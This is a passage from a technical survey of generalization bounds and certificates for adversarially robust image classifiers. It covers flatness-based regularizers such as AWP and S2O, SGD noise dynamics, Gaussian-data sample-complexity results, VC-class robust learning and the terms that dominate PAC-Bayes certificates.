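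The maximum penalizes a different kind of sharpness from the trace. Where the gradient is zero, the worst u of length r raises the loss by ½r² times the largest curvature, while Gaussian noise of the same typical length raises the expected loss by ½r² times the average curvature. If 100 of a network's 11 million directions have curvature 100 and the rest are flat, the largest curvature is about 110,000 times the average. The PAC-Bayes bound is therefore only a loose justification for AWP, since it depends on the average curvature alone.

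AWP nonetheless works well in practice. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares TRADES with and without AWP under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is stronger than PGD. On CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.7% for a ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 56.2% for a wide residual network. Clean accuracy changed by about a point or less.

### Trace-of-Hessian regularization

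Zifan Wang and colleagues followed the bound more closely in 2022. They minimized it over the posterior and obtained the objective

L̂(w) + ‖w‖²/(2βs₀²) + (s₀²/2)·Tr(H),

which is the formula above with the trace in place of the logarithm. Computing the full trace at every step takes too long for a large network, so they penalize only the part belonging to the last layer. That part has a closed form for cross-entropy. If a is the vector of activations entering the last layer and p_c is the predicted probability of class c, an example contributes

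‖a‖² · ( 1 − sum over classes of p_c² ).

With two classes, the second factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.02 when it gives one class a probability of 0.99. The penalty on a perturbed training example therefore shrinks as the network becomes confident about it, unless the activations grow. This makes the penalty less useful against robust overfitting, which develops late in training, when the network fits the perturbed training examples well. The penalty also ignores curvature in all layers but one.

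Wang and colleagues tested the method on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They reported that it matched or exceeded the robustness of earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with less memory and computation.

### Correlated weight noise

The bounds so far use independent noise in each weight, or leave the covariance to be optimized. Jin and colleagues extend the norm-based robust bound of Xiao and colleagues to noise with a correlation matrix R in each layer. In their complexity term, correlation adds −ln det R for each layer and multiplies the spectral complexity by a factor that grows with the largest eigenvalues of the correlations among rows and columns. They conclude that training should reduce the correlations, and call their method second-order statistics optimization (S2O).

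The theorem alone does not justify changing the weights, because the weight noise in a PAC-Bayes bound is chosen for the proof. Both correlation terms are smallest when the noise is independent, and one can choose independent noise for any network, which recovers the earlier bound. A justification requires the further assumption that the relevant noise is the one estimated from the network's own Hessian.

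To turn the correlation terms into a penalty, Jin and colleagues make a chain of approximations.

1. They replace the determinant and the eigenvalues by the sum of the squared entries of R. They prove that the quantities move together when all the off-diagonal entries are equal, and check the general case on 10,000 random matrices of size 9 × 9.
2. They estimate the noise covariance as the inverse of the Hessian, a method known as the Laplace approximation.
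3. They split each layer's Hessian into one factor for the incoming activations and one for the loss, and average the two factors separately.
4. They keep only the activation factor, and only for the last layer.

The remaining term is a penalty on the normalized inverse of the average of aaᵀ, computed once on clean inputs and once on perturbed ones. The off-diagonal entries of this inverse measure how strongly two activations are related once the others are accounted for, so in practice the method discourages redundant features just before the output. It adds about 20% to training time.

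Jin and colleagues report how the penalty's weight affects a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. All values are percentages.

| Penalty weight | PGD accuracy, training set | PGD accuracy, test set | Gap | AutoAttack accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 | 47.8 |
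| 0.3 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 | 46.7 |

The baseline's robust test error of 47.2% is close to the 46.7% that Rice and colleagues got from the best checkpoint of a similar network, so the gains probably add to those from early stopping. At a penalty weight of 0.1, test accuracy rises by 2.3 points under PGD and by 1.2 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. At 0.3, the gap is smallest, but accuracy is below the baseline under AutoAttack and still 1.5 points above it under PGD. This suggests that PGD misses more adversarial examples on the penalized network than on the baseline.

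Combined with TRADES and AWP, S2O raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.7% to 52.4% on the ResNet-18 but lowered it from 56.2% to 55.9% on the wide network.

### A bound that follows training over time

These methods treat the posterior as noise added to a trained network. Xu and Zhang, in the July 2026 version of their paper, instead use the distribution Q_t of the weights after t training steps, where the randomness comes from the choice of mini-batches. Each training run returns one draw from Q_t, so a bound on Q_t needs no artificial noise. The bound applies to the average result over training runs.

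To calculate Q_t, they assume that

- Q_t is Gaussian,
- the adversarial loss is close to quadratic in the region where Q_t puts its probability,
- the mini-batch noise in the gradient averages to zero at each step,
- the Hessian and the noise covariance stay fixed over short windows of training and share the same eigenvectors.

Stochastic gradient descent with momentum then becomes a linear system that separates into one small system per eigenvector of the Hessian. Let η be the learning rate, μ the momentum, λ the curvature along an eigenvector and c the variance of the gradient noise along it. If training has settled at this learning rate, the weights fluctuate in that direction with a variance s² such that

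λs² = ηc / [ (1 − μ)(2 − ηλ/(1 + μ)) ].

The term ½Tr(HΣ), which Xu and Zhang call the curvature-weighted variance, is half the sum of λs² over all directions. After a cut in the learning rate, a recursion gives the variance until the system settles again. The formula also requires λ < 2(1 + μ)/η, since otherwise the fluctuations grow without limit. With μ = 0.9, the curvature must be below 38 for a learning rate of 0.1 and below 380 for 0.01.

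Their account of robust overfitting has three stages.

1. Before the first cut, the high learning rate keeps training in regions of low curvature.
2. Just after the cut, λ and c are almost unchanged but η is ten times smaller, so the curvature-weighted variance falls at least tenfold. This matches the sudden improvement in robust test error.
3. The lower learning rate permits more curvature, and training moves into sharper regions to reduce the adversarial loss further. The variance term grows again, along with the robust test error.

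At each epoch, Xu and Zhang estimated the 20 largest curvatures on PGD examples, measured the gradient noise in the corresponding directions, and put both into the formulas. They did not measure the spread of the weights across repeated runs. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures rose about fourfold and the noise variances about twofold.

In their formula, the noise matters more than the curvature. When ηλ is small, λs² is close to ηc/(2(1 − μ)), which does not depend on λ. At a learning rate of 0.01, even if the curvature rose from its cap of 38 to 152, λs² would increase by a factor of only 1.5, while the doubled noise increases it by a factor of 2. Progressive sharpening may still cause the larger noise, but that does not follow from the formula.

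Results from other training methods support their account. In ordinary training, the curvature and noise fell to near zero after the second cut, and the clean test error didn't rise. With AWP, both grew much less than in plain adversarial training, but the training loss stayed high. Xu and Zhang's analysis indicates that a network needs a few sharp directions to reach a low adversarial loss, so they suggest penalizing curvature more selectively.

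### Why these methods give no certificates

All of them compute the training loss with PGD, which gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Replacing PGD with a verifier would still leave other problems.

Xu and Zhang's theorem includes the remainder of the second-order expansion, but nobody has an upper bound on it for a deep network. Their estimates omit this remainder, the training loss and the bound's constant terms. These omissions are reasonable for studying how a bound changes during training, but they rule out a numerical guarantee.

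Estimating only 20 directions changes the balance between the terms. Xu and Zhang argue that the rise in −ln det Σ after a learning-rate cut is too small to offset the fall in the variance term. This is plausible for 20 directions, since a tenfold drop in variance in all of them adds only 0.0015 to the bound through −ln det Σ when β = 15,500, as in an earlier example. But a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and if the variance fell tenfold in just 1% of the directions, the same term would add about 8.

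The weight-decay term is also large, at 450 for weights of Euclidean norm 30 with s₀ = 0.01 and β = 10,000. A prior centred on weights learned from separate data would reduce it, as in the certificates of Mustafa and colleagues, but these flatness methods do not use one. S2O's bound also omits constants and contains the product of the layers' spectral norms, which already makes the norm-based bounds vacuous.

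One can still certify a network after training it with a flatness penalty, because the kl bound holds for all posteriors. But the certificate would need the full KL divergence and a verified training error for noisy copies of the network, and the penalty provides neither.

### Whether flatness predicts the robust gap

A measure without a certificate could still be useful if it identified which networks will generalize. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings such as architecture, training method, batch size and early stopping. The robust generalization gap, measured with PGD, ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. They ranked the networks by each of many measures and used Kendall's coefficient to compare each ranking with the ranking by gap. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones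 and −1 for reversed ones.

| Measure, computed on the training set | Kendall coefficient with the robust gap |
|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes flatness, PGD examples | 0.59 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, clean examples | 0.05 |
| Estimated sharpness, PGD examples | −0.22 |
| Product of spectral norms (logarithm) | −0.13 |
| Average cross-entropy, PGD examples | −0.78 |

The PAC-Bayes measure, based on how much random weight noise a network tolerates, does fairly well on PGD examples. Its coefficient of 0.59 means that it orders about 80% of pairs correctly, but the training loss alone does better. The robust test accuracy never exceeded 65%, so a network that resists every attack on its training examples has a gap of at least 35 points between robust training and test accuracy. Any measure that reflects how well a network has fitted the perturbed training data will therefore correlate with the gap, which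 may explain part of the flatness measure's score.

The negative coefficient for estimated sharpness means sharper networks had slightly smaller gaps. Kim and colleagues conclude that flatness measures tend to correlate poorly with the gap, and that no measure they tested estimates it perfectly. The results also depend heavily on the training setup. When Kim and colleagues changed one setting at a time, the PAC-Bayes measure's average coefficient was between 0.50 and 0.82, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.58 across setups.

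Measures of ordinary generalization are unstable in the same way. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures by their worst performance over many training environments instead of their average. It found that none was reliable in every environment, though some worked in a large majority.

Experiments that change flatness directly are stronger evidence than rankings, but they change other things too. AWP lowers the curvature and improves robust accuracy, but it also raises the training loss, which usually comes with a smaller generalization gap. Separating the two effects would require comparing networks with equal robust training loss and different curvature.

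## Why robust generalization is harder to certify

Certificates for robust risk are worse than certificates for clean risk. This may be because robustness carries over to unseen data less well than accuracy does, or because the bounds are looser for a generalization gap of the same size.

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a ResNet trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 that reached about 96% accuracy on perturbed training images but only 47% on perturbed test images.

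Under the kl bound, such a gap requires a minimum KL divergence between posterior and prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the complexity term is at least the kl between training error and risk, whatever the prior. Here kl(0.04‖0.53) ≈ 0.58, so a stochastic classifier with these error rates and 50,000 examples needs a KL divergence of at least about 29,000. With zero training error and a clean risk of 5%, the minimum is only about 2,550. It is lower still for a network that does not overfit, such as the unpenalized ResNet-18 of Jin and colleagues, which would need at least 920 with its robust errors of 37.7% in training and 47.2% in testing.

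### Learning two Gaussian classes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a large gap can be unavoidable. Their data have two equally likely classes, y = −1 and y = +1, in d dimensions. An example of class y is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ has length √d and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c.

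One example (x, y) is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. The learner sets w = yx and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x′⟩ for a new input x′. Suppose d = 3,072, every entry of θ is −1 or +1, and the noise level is 3.7. The score ⟨w, x′⟩ then averages 3,072 toward the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 790, so the classifier errs on about 5 in 100,000 examples.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of that sum comes from noise in the single training example used to compute w. At ε = 1/4, the attack lowers the score by about 2,360 and raises the error to about 19%. When w is averaged over ten examples, the robust error is negligible.

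Schmidt and colleagues show that no learning algorithm can avoid needing more data as the dimension grows.

1. Draw the entries of θ from a standard normal distribution. Given the n training examples, θ has a Gaussian distribution with some mean m.
2. A new example of class +1 then has a Gaussian distribution centred at m, and one of class −1 has the same distribution centred at −m.
3. If no entry of m exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. The two classes now look the same, and any classifier errs on half of the examples.
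4. The entries of m grow with n. The largest stays below ε until n reaches the order of ε²√d/log d.

For any smaller n, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. A constant multiple of ε²√d examples is enough, so the two results nearly match.

The lower bound covers deep networks, since it holds for every algorithm. It also limits every certificate, because a valid upper bound on a risk near 1/2 cannot be much below 1/2. But the lower bound applies only to this data distribution, and it is weak in moderate dimensions. When ε = 1/4 and the noise is just low enough for one example to give 1% clean error, the exact form of the bound rules out robust learning from one example only if d is close to a million, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates.

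The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the data distribution. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues use inputs whose coordinates are all −1 or +1, each agreeing with a class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 undoes every perturbation with ε < 1, so one example is enough.

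Schmidt and colleagues' experiments are consistent with both models. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on that dataset, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Early stopping and weight perturbation have since recovered several points of robust accuracy without extra data, so a shortage of images can't explain the whole gap.

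### Input dimension in Rademacher bounds

Yin and colleagues compare clean and robust learning for all classifiers in a class at once. The Rademacher complexity of a class is the average, over random labels of −1 and +1 on the n examples, of the best correlation any function in the class achieves with those labels. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, twice this complexity plus a small term that depends on δ bounds the gap between training loss and risk for every function in the class.

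For linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack, the robust complexity is provably never below the clean one, and it grows with a power of the input dimension unless the ℓ1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values, is bounded. The ℓ1 norm appears because the attacker lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of about 55 if it is spread evenly over 3,072 pixels, and 10 if it is spread evenly over 100.

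Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, determine when such a dimension-dependent term appears for every ℓp attack. Under an ℓ2 attack the score falls by ε‖w‖₂, so limiting the Euclidean length of the weights is enough to avoid the term.

Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from nearly the same formula. If all inputs have length at most B, they bound the robust complexity of linear classifiers by

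( B · max‖w‖₂ + (ε/2) · max‖w‖₁ ) / √n,

where the maxima are over the class. Since both terms shrink like 1/√n, they conclude that perturbations have only a limited effect on generalization.

Typical image data support Khim and Loh here. With pixels between 0 and 1, B can be as large as √3,072 ≈ 55. If the weight vector has Euclidean length at most 1, the attack term at ε = 8/255 is at most 0.87, so requiring robustness raises the complexity by under 2%. The dimension matters much more if B stays fixed as d grows, but then the pixel values must shrink while ε stays the same. At B = 1 and d = 3,072, a typical pixel value is 0.018, so a perturbation of ε = 0.031 could erase the image.

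For neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the robust complexity that depends explicitly on the dimension. In their experiments, the robust gap grew with the dimension and shrank with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (Balda, Behboodi and colleagues, 2019) removes the explicit dependence on the dimension for networks with approximately sparse weights, but its bound applies to a compressed copy of the network. Khim and Loh obtain a bound for deep networks by letting the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each path from input to output, which overstates the attacker's power.

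A lower bound on the complexity of a class shows that some network in the class can have a large generalization gap, but not that adversarial training finds such a network. It also doesn't affect PAC-Bayes bounds, since they contain no term for the input dimension.

### Learning outside the class

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal showed in 2018 that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase when an adversary can perturb the inputs. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro gave an example of a class with VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn. They also proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable if the learner may return a classifier from outside the class, such as a majority vote of classifiers in it. Their bound on the number of training examples needed can be exponential in the VC dimension.

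Two papers remove this exponential dependence. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains classifiers on random resamples of the data, each time minimizing the worst-case training error, and takes their majority vote. If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, the vote's robust risk is of order V/n, where V is the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, obtain the same rate with a simpler scheme that keeps each example with probability 1/2. They also match the best clean rate when no classifier in the class has zero robust risk.

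Their proof for the case with a perfect classifier counts how often the vote fails on an example left out of training.

1. Suppose this happens for q of the n examples, and choose for each a perturbation at which the vote errs.
2. For each of the q examples, at least half of the subsets that omit it give a classifier that errs at its chosen perturbation. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets give classifiers that err on q/5 or more of the q perturbations.
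3. If q is at least V, the class can produce at most (eq/V)^V patterns of errors on the q perturbations. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from many subsets.
4. A classifier never errs on a perturbation of an example it trained on, so all those subsets omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do.
5. Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/V)^V, which fails once q exceeds 60V.

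The expected robust risk of a vote trained on n − 1 examples is therefore at most 60V/n. With 50,000 images, this bound is below 1 only if V is below 834. Modern networks have a far larger V, so the theorem gives them no certificate.

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness does not increase sample complexity if one makes no assumption about the data distribution. This is compatible with the Gaussian model. For the hardest distributions, a linear classifier in 3,072 dimensions needs thousands of examples with or without an attacker. The Gaussian classes are easier to learn, so clean learning needs one example, and robust learning needs more than one but far fewer than thousands.

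The vote can be robust even when its members are not, because its attacker must commit to a perturbation before the weights are drawn. Montasser notes that a single classifier trained on a random sample can keep a constant robust risk however large n is. But only a small share of such classifiers err on any one perturbation chosen before the sample. The PAC-Bayes theorem for the worst-case loss bounds R_ε(Q), the risk against an attacker who sees the weight draw. For a posterior made of these classifiers, every valid certificate for R_ε(Q) would therefore stay above a constant while the vote's robust risk went to zero.

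This limit comes from the method rather than the data, but that may be hard to exploit. Montasser proves that some classes require a number of training runs exponential in V, however many examples are available. With fewer runs, the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. Linear classifiers need only about V runs. Adversarial training only approximates the exact minimization that both papers assume. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

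### The price of a higher training error

The same KL divergence loosens the bound more when the training error is higher. The table uses the earlier worked example, with n = 30,000, a KL divergence of 1,000 and δ = 0.01.

| Training error | Certificate | Added by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.05 | 0.127 | 0.077 |
| 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.095 |
| 0.20 | 0.316 | 0.116 |
| 0.40 | 0.529 | 0.129 |
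| 0.60 | 0.721 | 0.121 |

The reason is sampling noise. An error that occurs 40% of the time varies more from sample to sample than one that occurs 5% of the time, and the amount the bound adds to the training error is roughly proportional to √(q(1 − q)), the standard deviation of a single 0–1 loss with mean q. For the bound to add only 0.077 at a training error of 0.40, the divergence would have to fall from 1,000 to about 350, or n would have to rise to about 84,000.

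High training error also loosens the bound without attacks, as with a classifier that has 40% training error on clean data. This affects robust certificates more often because robust training errors are usually high.

### Weight noise helps the attacker

Mustafa and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much weight noise strengthens an attack on a linear model by lengthening its weight vector. The bound is for the loss φ(t) = max(0, t), applied to t = −y⟨w, x⟩. Without weight noise, the worst loss within an ℓ2 ball of radius ε is φ(ε‖w‖ − y⟨w, x⟩). If Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to each of d ≥ 6 weights, the average worst loss is at least

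φ( ε‖w‖ − y⟨w, x⟩ + εΓ ), where Γ = min( (d − 1)s²/(8‖w‖), γ‖w‖ )

and γ = √(6(d − 1)²/(d(d + 5))) − 2. For a weight vector of length 1 in 784 dimensions with s = 0.03, Γ is about 0.09, so the proposition guarantees a 9% stronger attack. The actual effect is larger. The typical length of the noisy vector is √(1 + 784 × 0.03²) ≈ 1.31, which makes the attack about 30% stronger.

For example, if the noiseless model correctly classifies an MNIST image of length 9 with a score of 0.6, an attack with ε = 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.1, so the noiseless model is robust at this image. Weight noise makes the score fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.03 × 9 = 0.27.

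- Without an attack, a noisy model errs with probability 1.3%.
- If the attack still lowered the score by 0.5, the probability would be 36%.
- Since it actually lowers the score by about 0.65, the probability is 58%.

The small robust margin loosens the bound more here than the longer weight vector does. To bring the robust error back to 1.3%, s would have to fall to about 0.005. With the same distance between the centres of the prior and posterior, the KL divergence would then rise from 1,000 to about 39,000. On 30,000 examples, that gives a certificate above 0.7 even with zero training error.

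Mustafa and colleagues prove this only for linear models, and smoothing the input limits the effect.

### Errors that no attack could cause

The training term of a valid certificate also counts as errors the examples that are robust but that the verifier cannot prove to be robust. With smoothing, this can happen even when the class probabilities are known exactly, because the certified radius is computed for the worst-case classifier with those probabilities.

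For example, suppose the base classifier is right as long as its input moves by less than 1 in each of ten perpendicular directions, and wrong otherwise. With smoothing noise σ = 0.5, the base classifier is right on 63% of noisy copies, which gives a certified radius of 0.16. The smoothed prediction changes only at a distance of about 0.65. At ε = 0.5 the certified loss is therefore 1, although no attack within that distance succeeds.

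Each additional point of certified error raises the certificate by about 1.4 points when the training error is 0.05, but by about one point when it is 0.40. Each point of verification slack therefore loosens the certificate more when the network is otherwise good.

### Which term dominates

The calculation below adds the effects one at a time to the clean worked example. The values for the verification slack and the larger divergence are invented, and the number of weight draws, 300, comes from Mustafa and colleagues.

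| Change, added to those above it | Certificate |
|---|---|
| None (clean training error 0.05, KL 1,000) | 0.127 |
| Robust training error 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Verifier rejects another 0.05 of examples | 0.58 |
| Training error estimated from 300 weight draws | 0.67 |
| KL divergence 3,000 | 0.75 |

The robust training error has by far the largest effect on the certificate. Of the increase from 0.127 to 0.53, the higher error accounts for 0.35 and the looser bound at that error for 0.05. Estimating from 300 draws also raises the certificate, but most of that increase is not due to robustness, since the clean certificate would also rise, from 0.127 to about 0.20.

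In the published bounds that are non-vacuous, the training term is larger than the complexity term. Certified error makes up most of each certificate from Mustafa and colleagues, even if their Monte Carlo correction is too small. In the norm-based bounds, the complexity term is much larger than the training term.

Mustafa and colleagues found that adversarial training did not noticeably widen the gap between the certified training error and the bound. The formula predicts this if the divergence stays about the same, because the amount the formula adds to the training error hardly varies for training errors between 0.3 and 0.6. Their result is evidence that adversarial training need not push a smoothed posterior further from its prior. It doesn't show that the true robust gap is small for ordinary networks, because both errors they compare are certified errors of smoothed networks with a KL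 penalty.

In the worked example, reducing the KL divergence from 1,000 to zero would lower the robust certificate from 0.53 to 0.41. Halving the robust training error while keeping the divergence at 1,000 would lower it to 0.32. But a lower training error helps only if the divergence stays small. The overfitted ResNet at the start of this section had a robust training error of 4%, but no valid certificate for a stochastic classifier with the same error rates could be below 0.53.
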